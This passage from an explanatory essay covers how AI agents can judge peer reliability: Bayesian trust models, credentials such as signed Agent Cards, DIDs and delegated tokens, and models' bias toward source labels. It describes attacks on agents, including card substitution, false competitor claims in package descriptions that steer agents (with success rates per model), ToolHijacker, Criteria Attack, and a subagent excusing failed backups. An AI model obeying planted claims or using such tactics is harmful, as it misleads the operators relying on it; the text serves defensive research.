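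Participants believed claims less after learning that the speaker was unreliable. Collins and colleagues take this as support for Olsson's model, since a merely random source should leave belief unchanged. But participants first rated the claims without knowing who had made them, and may have assumed an ordinary, fairly trustworthy speaker. Their belief may then have fallen simply because they dropped that assumption when they learned that the speaker was a drug addict.

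### Whether revising trust entrenches beliefs

If an agent trusts sources less when their claims surprise it, mistaken beliefs will lead it to distrust the sources that could correct it. Collins and colleagues see this as a likely cause of political polarisation, because people can distrust anyone who disagrees with them without catching that person in an error.

The effect does not show up in belief after a single report. Suppose two agents each have a trust of 0.8 in a peer, but one gives the peer's claim a prior of 0.1 and the other 0.9. After the peer's report, their beliefs move closer together, to 0.50 and 0.988, but their trust in the peer moves apart, to 0.44 and 0.88.

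This difference can spread to other subjects. Suppose the same peer makes a second, unrelated claim, to which both agents initially give a probability of 0.5. Another peer, whom both trust at 0.7, denies it. With a still at 0.5, the agent that doubted the first claim ends with a belief of 0.31 in the second, and the other agent ends with 0.73, even though both heard the same messages and followed the same rule.

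Neither agent has made a mistake in reasoning, so polarisation alone does not prove bias. But this doesn't explain all polarisation. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Yet the participants had no obvious reason to trust one study more than the other before reading them. With equal trust and *a* = 0.5, the two studies would cancel out and leave everyone's beliefs unchanged.

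The danger may be greater in large groups. *Knowledge through social networks* describes simulations in which agents judged sources by how well the sources' claims fit what the agents already believed. Even agents that started identical became polarised, particularly when outside evidence was less reliable and the network was larger. In some conditions, though, the same strategy made agents more accurate.

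An agent could avoid the problem by never letting content change its trust in a peer, but it would then be slow to notice a compromised one. Suppose a peer with a trust of 0.8 makes three unrelated claims, each with a prior of 0.1. If trust is fixed, the agent gives each claim a probability of 0.50. If trust can change, the agent gives the third claim a probability of only 0.13, and its trust in the peer falls to 0.03 before it has checked any of the claims. However, a reliable peer that made three surprising but true claims would lose trust in the same way.

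Checking some of the claims is a better remedy. If the two agents that disagreed about the first claim establish that it was true, both should raise their trust in the peer to 0.89, whatever they believed beforehand. They would then also agree about the second claim, at 0.75. If the first claim turns out to be false, both should stop trusting the peer, at least in the Bovens-Hartmann model, and they would again agree.

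## Whether an agent can learn who is reliable from messages alone

An agent that can check some of a peer's claims can use the results to decide how far to trust the rest. Often, though, an agent can check none of them and has only the messages and its own view of what is likely. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways of judging a source. Outcome-based learning checks the source's past reports against what turned out to be true. Expectation-based learning checks them against what the hearer already believes, as the models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson do.

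Doctors can learn how accurate a pregnancy test is by waiting to see who has a baby. A jury has to judge a witness without any such result. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, gives the jury's case as a reason for wanting a second method, which judges a source by how well its claims fit what one already expects. People use both methods. Collins and colleagues found that people trust a speaker less after an unexpected claim, even if nobody has told them whether it was true. When participants in *Mechanisms of mistrust* were told whether reports were true, they tended to learn to ignore useless sources and to believe the opposite of what a reliably wrong source reported.

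Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out that outcome-based learning takes the final outcome as certain, and ask what justifies that certainty. An agent that tests a backup by restoring it relies on the restore program, which could also be faulty. This philosophical difficulty matters less in practice, because an operator can examine the restore program once and then use it to test many peers.

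### Ten reports from an unknown source

The same three researchers used simulations to test how well expectation-based learning works, first in the 2018 paper and again in the later comparison of the two models by Merdes and colleagues. In each run, an agent received ten reports about one claim. The source's accuracy ranged from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 1,000 runs at each setting. The agent began by expecting the source to be right about two thirds of the time. Some agents revised this expectation after each report and others never did. The error was the squared difference between the agent's final belief and the truth.

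Agents that never revised their trust were nearly as accurate as those that did. Revising trust with Olsson's model made beliefs slightly worse when the source was much better than chance. No agent that began with mild trust discovered a consistent liar unless it knew how often such claims are true.

In Olsson's model, an agent can come to trust a liar more. Suppose a claim is true, the agent gives it a probability of 0.5, and a liar denies it three times. The agent's trust in the liar starts at 0.67. The first denial lowers the agent's belief in the claim to 0.33 but does not change its trust, because at 0.5 the agent had no expectation either way. The second denial agrees with what the agent now believes, so its trust rises. After the third, its belief is 0.10 and its trust is 0.75. An honest source denying a false claim would have produced the same numbers. An agent with fixed trust ends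 with almost the same belief, 0.11, so revising trust has not helped.

Knowing the base rate (how often claims of this kind are true) helped only partly. Agents that revised their trust then did somewhat better than agents that didn't, and their estimates of the source improved, but both kinds still made large errors over much of the range. Suppose 90 per cent of such claims are true, and a source denies this one in nine of its ten reports. If an agent starts with a trust of two thirds (spread so that each accuracy x has a weight proportional to x) and calculates from all ten reports at once, it gives the claim a probability of 0.64. With fixed trust, it would give 0.03. If the claim is true and the source is a liar, revising trust prevents a bad mistake. But if the claim is one of the rare false ones and the source is honest, the same ten reports still lead the agent to 0.64, and fixed trust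 would have been more accurate.

Base rates are more useful when a source reports on many different claims. If backups complete on 90 per cent of nights, a peer that reports on each of them with accuracy x should report success on a share of 0.1 + 0.8x. A peer that reports success on 18 nights out of 100 therefore seems to have an accuracy of only 0.1. If half of the backups failed, the expected share would be 0.5 whatever the peer's accuracy, and the agent would learn nothing. A peer can also defeat the method by reporting success on 90 random nights out of 100, which would make it appear perfectly accurate under this formula.

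Merdes concludes from the simulations that expectation-based learning fails systematically in unfavourable conditions, but can beat a fixed guess if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough. Experiments with language models fit this. One of the small models that Zhou and colleagues trained picked out the most reliable peer at least 96 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro, but about half the time on GPQA, where the questions are harder to grade without an answer key.

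### Order effects and the weight of initial trust

Merdes and colleagues describe a dilemma for an agent that has only messages. If it takes the shortcut of keeping only its latest belief and level of trust, its conclusions depend on the order of the reports. Processing all the reports together avoids this, but then the agent's initial trust determines what it ends up believing.

For the first half of the dilemma, suppose a monitoring program reports three times that a disk is failing and three times that it isn't. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the disk is failing and the same mild trust as before:

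| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, "failing" reports first | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Belief, "not failing" reports first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Trust, either order | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Belief with fixed trust, "failing" first | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

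The evidence is evenly balanced, so the agent should end at 0.50, but it leans towards whatever it heard first. By the time the fourth report arrives, the agent is fairly sure of the opposite of what the report says, so it takes the report partly as a sign that the program is unreliable. The later reports therefore count for less than the earlier ones.

The lean is small after six reports, but it can last in a group. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents that received evidence about a true claim and told their neighbours what they believed when they were confident. When the evidence was right 66 per cent of the time, networks whose agents revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but networks with fixed trust later overtook them. In some of the networks with revised trust, the agents had split into two camps, each treating the other's messages as evidence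 for its own view. The researchers did not fully agree on how to interpret this, since a quick answer can be more useful than an accurate one, for example when there may be a tiger in the forest.

An agent with a message log can avoid the order effect by recalculating from all six reports, which gives 0.50 in any order. In *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) suggest instead storing a probability for every combination of claim and reliability. This takes only four numbers for one claim and one source, but 300 yes-or-no questions would need 2^300, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pilgrim and colleagues think that people forget the connections between claims and reliability because nobody could remember them all, and that this causes several kinds of confirmation bias. An agent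 with a handful of peers could probably keep them.

The second half of the dilemma is harder to resolve. Suppose the monitoring program reports "failing" eight times and "not failing" twice. Either the disk is failing and the program is usually right, or the disk is fine and the program is usually wrong. The reports fit both explanations equally well. An agent that starts with a trust of two thirds in the program ends with a belief of 0.75 that the disk is failing, while one that starts with a trust of one third ends with a belief of 0.25.

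More reports hardly help. If the program keeps reporting "failing" 80 per cent of the time, the first agent's belief never settles above 0.80, even after a million reports. By then the agent knows that the program's accuracy is either 0.8 or 0.2, but its only reason to favour one over the other is its initial trust in the program.

An agent can avoid this problem by assuming that nobody lies. In the simulations by Pilgrim and colleagues, a reliable source was right 75 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 50 per cent, so a source that kept repeating itself eventually won the agent's trust. They note that if they had allowed for consistent liars, trust could have moved towards zero instead. The assumption may be reasonable for subagents that one company runs on its own machines, but an agent in an open network has to allow for sources that lie.

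### Whether agreement between peers can replace known outcomes

An agent with several peers can also estimate their reliability from how often they agree. If three peers have the same accuracy x and make independent errors, any two of them agree with probability x² + (1 − x)². If they agree 68 per cent of the time, x is either 0.8 or 0.2, and an agent that assumes its peers are better than chance can conclude that it is 0.8. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) explains that statisticians have used methods of this kind since 1979, usually assuming that errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful for language models because they share training data and methods. Three copies that always made the same mistakes would agree 100 per cent of the time, and the formula would give them an accuracy of 1.

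Chen and colleagues work out what can still be inferred without the assumption. Suppose a panel of models reads a large set of backup logs and labels 60 per cent of them as complete. With no outside information about the models' errors, the true share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, because the models might give the same answers whether or not the backups had completed. Adding the assumption that complete backups are at least as likely as failed ones to get the label doesn't narrow the range, because the two could still be equally likely to get it.

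Outside information changes this a great deal. Suppose separate tests show that the labels are right for at least 90 per cent of complete backups and at least 90 per cent of failed ones. By Chen and colleagues' bounds, the true share of complete backups is then between 56 per cent, which is (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.9, and 67 per cent, which is 0.6 ÷ 0.9.

The errors of current models are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. Among ten judges built from small open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. A panel of n judges is equivalent to n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation] independent judges, or about 3.5 in this case. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92 per cent on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they came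 from different companies, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was still right 93 per cent of the time, but the researchers could establish this only because they had the right answers. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes.

### Sources that vouch for themselves

A source can also try to influence how its audience judges sources. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, model a learner who follows one stream of testimony, such as a news site, and cannot observe what it describes. He starts with a probability of 0.6 that the source is trustworthy. Each new instalment has a probability of 0.8 if the source is trustworthy and 0.2 if it isn't. Three instalments raise his confidence in the source from 0.60 to 0.86, then 0.96, then 0.99, although nothing outside the stream has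 confirmed any of them.

In their model, this happens even if the source only repeats itself. That part seems to depend on a mistake, because a source that has made a claim once will probably repeat it whether or not it is true. A careful Bayesian would give the repetition a likelihood ratio close to 1, but an agent could easily make this mistake if the same status report keeps reappearing in its context.

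The learner becomes interpretively blind if he also assumes the source's coverage is complete, so anything it leaves out is probably false. As his confidence in the source approaches 1, the probability he gives to conflicting or merely different testimony approaches 0, so he discounts any evidence that could have changed his mind.

In what Bayesians call hierarchical learning, a learner asks what makes any source trustworthy, such as consistency, successful predictions or agreement with others, and then applies those standards to his own sources. Asher and Hunter prove that this fails if the testimony is "argumentatively complete", which means that the source can answer every doubt, including doubts about the standards it should meet. If a critic points to a failed prediction, the source attacks the critic. If the critic defends the standard, the source attacks the standard, and so on. They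 model this as a game in which an investigator offers the learner reasons to consider other testimony, and show that the investigator has no winning strategy.

The proof assumes that the learner must reject any proposal he has an argument against, and the source always supplies such an argument. Asher and Hunter call this assumption the weak link. They suggest that a learner should not accept all attacks equally and should be sceptical of a source that promotes itself as the whole truth. Their learner also cannot observe the world directly, whereas an agent with tools often can.

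Tools help only if the source cannot persuade the agent to disregard their results. Suppose a subagent's backups keep failing to restore, and each time it sends a plausible explanation, such as an outdated test machine, a dropped network connection, or a moved file. An agent that weighs each explanation separately might never lower its trust. The operator can prevent this by deciding beforehand which results count as failures and having ordinary software record them regardless of the explanations.

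### How many known outcomes an agent needs

An agent system therefore has to get some information from outside the messages. It can wait for outcomes, ask peers questions it already knows the answers to, or check a few reports independently. Test questions are useful for rare events. The storage agent could learn from ordinary work how often its peer's backups restore, but it might wait years to find out whether the peer can recognise a damaged database. An operator could instead make ten small databases, damage five and ask the peer to report on each.

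The beta distribution turns the results into an estimate. If the agent starts by giving equal weight to every accuracy from 0 to 1, then after r right answers and w wrong ones its opinion is a Beta(r + 1, w + 1) distribution, with an average of (r + 1) ÷ (r + w + 2). If the peer gets nine databases right and one wrong, this is Beta(10, 2), and the average is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The estimate sharpens as the number of tests grows:

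| Right answers | Estimated accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None asked | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

Ten answers are enough to identify a consistent liar, even though they leave a wide interval. A peer with one right answer out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 0.17 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.41, which doesn't overlap with the other peer's. On these estimates, a report from the other peer multiplies the odds that a claim is true by five, while a report from this one divides them by five. Initial trust also matters less as answers accumulate. After 90 right answers out of 100, agents that started with a trust of two thirds and one third would estimate the peer's accuracy at 0.89 and 0.88, respectively.

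An agent can use an imperfect independent check to estimate a peer's accuracy, as long as the check's error rate is known and its errors are unrelated to the peer's. If a check is right 95 per cent of the time and agrees with the peer on 86 per cent of reports, the peer's accuracy is (0.86 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, or 0.9. All of these estimates assume that the peer will behave later as it does in the tests, but an attacker may deliberately behave differently.

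The agent must also decide which checks are worth making. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven language models 324 tasks with imperfect partners and calculated the best decision at each of three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 97 per cent of tasks. The other six models often chose tests they didn't need. In one task, a test cost 0.30 and lowered the expected loss by only 0.046, but all six chose it. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to test in 29 of the 32 cases where the best choice was not to.

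Sonnet was much worse at learning from ordinary work. In one task, an agent could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, or rely on one adviser. Reserving both had a slightly lower initial cost (1.837 against 1.860), but the agent would learn only whether at least one route had worked. If it relied on one adviser, it would learn whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet reserved both. Across 15 tasks where accepting a higher initial cost to learn about a partner lowered the expected total cost, Sonnet chose the lower initial cost in 14, and Sol in none.

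Good estimates of reliability do not guarantee good decisions either. In 24 of the tasks, Chu and Huang gave the models exact probabilities for their partners' reliability. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result in repeated negotiations, where agents scored their counterparts after each game. The scores were accurate, but without guidance on how to use them, the agents did not do significantly better than agents that kept no scores.

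## What an authenticated identity proves

An agent can use a peer's track record only if it knows which messages come from that peer. Two hundred accurate backup reports are no evidence about a message from somebody else who uses the peer's name. Credentials are supposed to solve this problem, but a receiving agent may want to learn five different things from one:

- who sent the message
- whether anyone altered it on the way
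- what the sender has permission to do
- whether the sender is competent
- whether the sender has standing, meaning the right to make claims about this subject

Signatures can identify a sender and expose alterations, and tokens can prove permission. Neither shows that the sender is competent or has standing.

### Agent Cards

Before one agent gives another a task over the A2A protocol, it reads the other's Agent Card. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, clients should check the server's TLS certificate, the kind that secure websites use. A valid certificate shows that the client has reached the server at the web address it contacted, and the encrypted connection stops anyone from altering the data in transit.

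The provider can also sign the card itself, though this is optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, explains that anyone who can substitute a card can send the client's requests to another machine or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. To sign the card, the provider first puts it into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spare spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then signs that text, and the client puts the card it received into the same form before checking the signature.

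*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. A signature defeats this attack if the client already knows the trusted agent's key. If the client accepts any valid signature, the attacker can sign the copy with their own key. Ghumare therefore has the client verify the signature first, then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

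The provider also writes the card's list of skills, so a valid signature proves only that the provider claims the agent has them. The signature covers only the card, so the receiver needs the encrypted connection or a separate signature to authenticate a later message such as "The backup has completed."

### Decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that an operator can create without asking a central authority. It leads to a document that usually contains public keys, and whoever holds a matching secret key can prove control of the name. In March 2026, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published version 1.1 of the DID specification as a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which it asks developers to try out a standard.

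*Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) leaves the task of connecting a DID with a human-readable name to other standards. An agent can therefore know that two messages came from holders of the same key without knowing which company controls the key. The agent can still keep a track record for the DID, but an operator can abandon a bad record by creating a new DID.

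Even the link between key and sender is uncertain. Sporny and colleagues warn that cryptography alone cannot show whether a thief has copied a key, because the thief and the owner would produce equally valid proofs. They expect systems that make high-stakes decisions to look for other evidence as well. An owner can also reuse a DID for a different subject, so a company could replace the agent behind an identifier without changing the identifier.

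A verifiable credential is a set of claims about a subject, signed by an issuer. For example, a testing laboratory could certify that it had restored 199 of an agent's 200 test backups. The receiving agent can verify that the laboratory issued the credential and that nobody has changed it since. But according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), verifying a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

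The receiving agent still has to judge whether the laboratory is honest and tests the right things. This may be easier than judging each peer, since one laboratory could certify thousands of agents.

### Delegated tokens

A token is a piece of data that an agent presents to a service to prove it has permission to do something. The simplest kind, a bearer token, works for anyone who holds it. If an orchestrator passes its own bearer token to a subagent, the subagent can do everything the orchestrator can, and so can anyone who steals the token.

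*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares several standards that improve on this. With OAuth token exchange, an agent trades its token for a new one that records on whose behalf the next agent acts. Any holder of a macaroon, another kind of token, can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. An orchestrator that manages all of a company's storage could give a subagent a macaroon that allows it only to read the old volume, and only until midnight. Other standards tie a token to one holder, so a thief cannot use it elsewhere.

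No single standard provides all of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, limits each token to one server under its July 2026 rules, but it doesn't narrow permissions each time one agent delegates to another. Deployed servers often provide even less. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, examined 7,973 live MCP servers and found that over 40 per cent offered tools without any authentication.

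Dantuluri and Sundi built a program that issues tokens with narrowed permissions and checks every action against them. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who controlled a subagent could take all 8,100 actions if the subagent held the orchestrator's bearer token, but only 1.5 on average if it held a narrowed one. This result follows almost directly from the design, because 1.5 is the average number of actions in the delegated tasks. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The design still rests on a sound principle, that software outside the model must enforce the permissions, because an attacker who controls the model controls any decision left to it.

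Narrowed tokens limit the harm a hijacked agent can do, but they don't make its reports more believable. An attacker who uses a planted instruction to take over the storage agent's peer also gains control of the peer's valid tokens and signing keys.

Official permissions can also be a poor guide to what an agent can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, in three coding agents. One of these, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts the normal way of editing files. But the agent can still edit them by running commands, so it can bring about the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in its ordinary mode. In Codex, "Full Access" added only two outcomes to the 597 that were possible with approval. Its main effect was to let the agent bring about every outcome alone, compared with 53 per cent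 before. Subagents can also inherit such powers, so more agents can misuse them.

The table sums up what a receiving agent can establish from each credential, assuming that nobody has stolen a key:

| Credential | Sender | Alterations | Permission | Competence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate | Which server it has reached | In transit | No | No | No |
| Signed Agent Card | Who signed the card | To the card | No | Provider's own claim | No |
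| DID and signed message | Who controls the identifier | To the message | No | No | No |
| Verifiable credential | Who issued the credential | To the credential | Issuer's word, if included | Issuer's word, if included | Issuer's word, if included |
| Delegated token | Sometimes, on whose behalf the agent acts | To the token | Yes | No | No |

### Adding impersonation to the Bayesian model

The Bovens-Hartmann model assumes that a message comes from the source it names. To drop this assumption, let q be the agent's probability, before it reads the message, that the message is genuine. Suppose also that an impostor always asserts the claim, true or not. For example, an attacker who wants the agent to delete the old volume would always report a completed backup. As before, r is the agent's trust in the real peer, and a is the chance that the peer would make this report if it were unreliable.

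1. If the claim is true, the real peer makes the report with probability r + (1 − r)a, and an impostor certainly makes it. So P(report if true) = q[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − q).
2. If the claim is false, the real peer makes the report only if it is unreliable, but an impostor still certainly makes it. So P(report if false) = q(1 − r)a + (1 − q).
3. The likelihood ratio is P(report if true) ÷ P(report if false).

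With r at 0.8 and a at 0.5, a message that is certainly genuine has a likelihood ratio of 9, as in the earlier example. If q is 0.95, the two probabilities become 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905 and 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145, and the ratio drops to about 6.2.

If the real peer is perfect, r is 1 and the ratio simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 − q). At a q of 0.95, therefore, no source can have a ratio above 20, however reliable it is. The table gives the ratio for four levels of trust, with a still at 0.5:

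| Chance that the message is genuine (q) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.99 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 67 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 199 | No limit |

Authentication raises q but doesn't change r. Suppose that one impostor in 100 has stolen the peer's key. A valid signature then raises q from 0.95 to 0.9995, and the ratio for a peer with a trust of 0.8 returns to almost 9. No signature can raise it above 9. Authentication helps most when the peer is reliable. Certainty about the sender raises the ratio from 18 to 199 for a peer with a trust of 0.99, but only from 2.7 to 3 for a peer with a trust of 0.5.

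A surprising message is also evidence against its own credential. If q is 0.95, the chance of an impostor is 5 per cent before the storage agent reads the message. A report that the backup is complete, which the agent expected, raises that chance only to 6 per cent. A report that the database is damaged beyond repair raises it to 23 per cent, if the agent had given such damage a probability of 0.1. The agent's belief in the damage then rises to 0.41, compared with 0.50 if the message were certainly genuine.

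These figures depend on what an impostor would want to say. An attacker who only wants the old volume deleted has no reason to report a damaged database, so the risk of that attacker hardly weakens the report of damage. A hijacked peer is a different problem because its messages are genuine, so even a perfect signature does not help. The agent has to account for hijacking by lowering r.

### "Says" and "controls"

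Computer scientists have long separated hearing a claim from accepting it. They do this in authorization logics, which are formal languages for deciding what a system should allow. When a peer reports a completed backup, the receiving agent may at first conclude only this:

peer says (the backup has completed)

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) cites two languages, DKAL and Binder, that separate what a speaker says from what the hearer concludes. In DKAL, a hearer learns only that the speaker made the claim, and needs a further rule before it can treat the claim as known. Binder keeps the word "says" on every statement from outside, so that a system cannot confuse such statements with its own conclusions.

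One such further rule uses the word "controls". "A controls s" means that if A says s, then s. The storage agent could then reason as follows:

1. The peer says that the backup has completed.
2. The peer controls statements about whether backups have completed.
3. Therefore, the backup has completed.

A valid signature supports only the first line. The second has to come from whoever sets the agent's rules, such as its operator.

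For permissions, the second line is often easy to justify. When the owner of a volume says that an agent may delete it, that statement creates the permission. But a report that a backup completed doesn't make it true. For a factual claim, "controls" amounts to setting both q and r to 1 on one subject. An operator who puts r at 0.8 can't express this in the rule, and must either accept all of the peer's reports on the subject or require something more. "Controls" therefore suits permissions, while the Bayesian model is better suited to factual claims.

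Standing is a weaker condition than control. A system considers a source's claims only on subjects where the source has standing, and it may still doubt them. It ignores the source's claims on other subjects, even true ones.

### False claims by genuine publishers

Louck and colleagues tested how agents respond when a genuine source makes a false claim about somebody else. An agent had to choose between two software packages in a registry, an online catalogue. Each entry contained facts from the registry, such as the date of the latest release, and a description by the publisher. In one case, the package connreef had 69 times as many weekly downloads as its competitor, poolwarden, and its latest release was fourteen months newer. But poolwarden's publisher falsely claimed in the description that poolwarden was connreef's successor and that development of connreef had stopped, and the agent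 installed poolwarden.

The researchers built 72 such cases from 24 pairs of packages. The false claim succeeded in all 72 against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which never chose the wrong package without the claim. Adding a valid signature reduced the number only to 69. The signature proved that the publisher had produced its own package, but in half of the replies the model cited it as a reason to believe the claim about the competitor.

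The researchers then explicitly presented each description as a statement by its publisher. The attack again succeeded in all 72 cases. The model repeated that the publisher had said something and then reasoned as though it were true, a step that authorization logics forbid. A warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the successes to 51. Labeling the false sentence itself as one that must not determine the choice reduced them to three. In those three cases, the model apparently mistook the label for the registry's own warning about the honest package.

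A publisher that wants to win customers may say that its competitor is finished whether or not this is true, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A good Bayesian would have barely updated on it, even without the label. Deleting the sentence has much the same effect.

### Checking standing

Louck and colleagues propose deleting such sentences before the agent chooses. A separate language model looks for claims about other packages in each description. A simple rule then allows a claim only if it is about the publisher's own package or the registry has authorised the publisher to make that kind of claim. The check does not test whether the claim is true, which may be impossible to find out. For instance, whether a project has quietly stopped depends on its maintainers' intentions, but the registry always has a record of who published an entry.

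Without a defence, 131 of 144 attacks across two models succeeded. The check stopped 130 of them and changed none of 348 choices between honest listings. In the remaining case, the attacker had added a second sentence about its own package, on which it had standing. When another model tried to evade the check, most of its attempts got through, but they were so vague that they changed only 6 of 348 choices.

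The check has several costs:

- It adds about 13 per cent to the price of each decision.
- It flags some honest claims, though only in 6 of 645 pairs of real listings. One publisher, for example, had written that its package "runs faster" than the package it replaces.
- Individual verdicts are not very consistent. When a second model did the reading, the two models flagged eight pairs between them but agreed on only two.
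- Deletion can remove too much. When the researchers deleted suspect sentences from all listings without checking standing first, the affected publishers kept only 28 per cent of their descriptions in tests with one model and 42 per cent with the other. This changed 0.9 and 2.6 per cent of honest choices, respectively.

The most serious drawback is that the check would delete a publisher's true warning about a security hole in another publisher's package. Louck and colleagues suggest that registries authorise recognised security teams to make such claims, but the check would still delete a warning from an unknown programmer who found the hole first.

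The check also misses two published attacks. In ToolHijacker, an attacker optimises its own tool's description so that agents choose it. The description passes because every publisher has standing to describe its own tool. For the same reason, a publisher that lies about its own product will always pass. In Criteria Attack, an attacker plants rules for choosing between packages, such as which qualities matter most. These rules are not claims about any of the packages, so there is no package for which to check the attacker's standing.

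How much a system needs the check depends on its model. Across thirteen other models, the attack's success rate ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to 87.5 per cent for Mistral Nemo, although GPT-5.5 faced only 24 of the 72 cases. When the researchers deleted the false sentence, the models still chose wrongly in 44 of the 426 cases where the attack had succeeded. The attack probably did not cause some of these errors, since 28 choices stayed wrong even when the researchers deleted the entire description. The researchers had predicted that the attack would survive on at most one of the thirteen models, but it survived on seven.

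The false claims also had much less effect when a number directly settled the choice. In a shopping version of the test, the agent had to choose by star rating, and neither of two sets of false claims changed more than 4 of 59 choices.

All the false claims in the main tests were invented, because nobody can be sure which real claims about competitors are false. But the check flagged 89 of 90 attacks from an earlier set of shopping scenarios that the researchers had not built for this test.

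In the storage example, the operator could give the peer standing on backups but not on the health of the database. The agent would then ignore the report of damage, even if its signature was valid. This would protect the company if an attacker were using the peer to get the database shut down, but it would be a bad mistake if the peer had noticed real damage while copying the files. A better rule might be that the agent can check the database in response to a report without standing, but never shut it down based on that report alone.

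## How language models weigh source labels against content

A credential helps only if the receiving agent gives it the right weight. Researchers can measure that weight by showing a model the same text under different names and comparing its responses. Any difference comes from the name, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because who wrote a text can be evidence of its reliability.

### When a label should change a decision

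On the Bayesian view, an agent is right to favour a source if the source's name predicts the quality of its messages on the question at hand, and if the agent gives the name no more weight than that prediction justifies. It follows that the name should matter less as the content settles more of the question, and that two labels carrying the same information should get the same weight.

How often a model picks one source over another does not show how much more it trusts that source. Suppose a model must choose between two reports that are identical except for their sources, and it rates the first source as right 81 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Its best policy is to choose the first source every time, so a 100 per cent preference would reflect a one-point difference in trust. To measure how strongly the model favours the first source, an experimenter has to give the second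 source's report better content.

### Identical articles under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on pairs of news stories or research papers that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets or journals. The larger models strongly preferred some sources and largely agreed on which, while several of the smallest had weak preferences. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports similar preferences among 13 models that read contradictory claims. Overall, these models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

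Some of these preferences matched the source's expertise. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 per cent of comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but in 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97 per cent of the time for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. This seems reasonable, because a journal's name gives readers some information about a paper's peer review that the text alone doesn't.

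Other preferences are harder to defend. The models often treated a source that was "K years old" differently from one "established in year Y", even when the two phrases gave the same age. GPT-4.1-nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when it was identified by its full name, but in only 53 per cent when it was identified by its handle on X. Khan and colleagues think the model probably failed to connect this handle with the organisation, though a careful reader might trust a handle less because handles are easier to imitate.

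The researchers also tested models on real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the left-leaning or centrist names. The names had a large effect even though the models could read all three articles.

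Telling models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. But when the researchers told GPT-4.1-nano to focus on price when choosing among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest one 70 per cent of the time, up from 48.4 per cent. Models may be better at following instructions to look for something than instructions to ignore something.

### Worse items from favoured websites

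Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 agents that searched the live web for products, accommodation or scholarly papers. Real search results differ in quality and in their position on the page, so the researchers had to match them:

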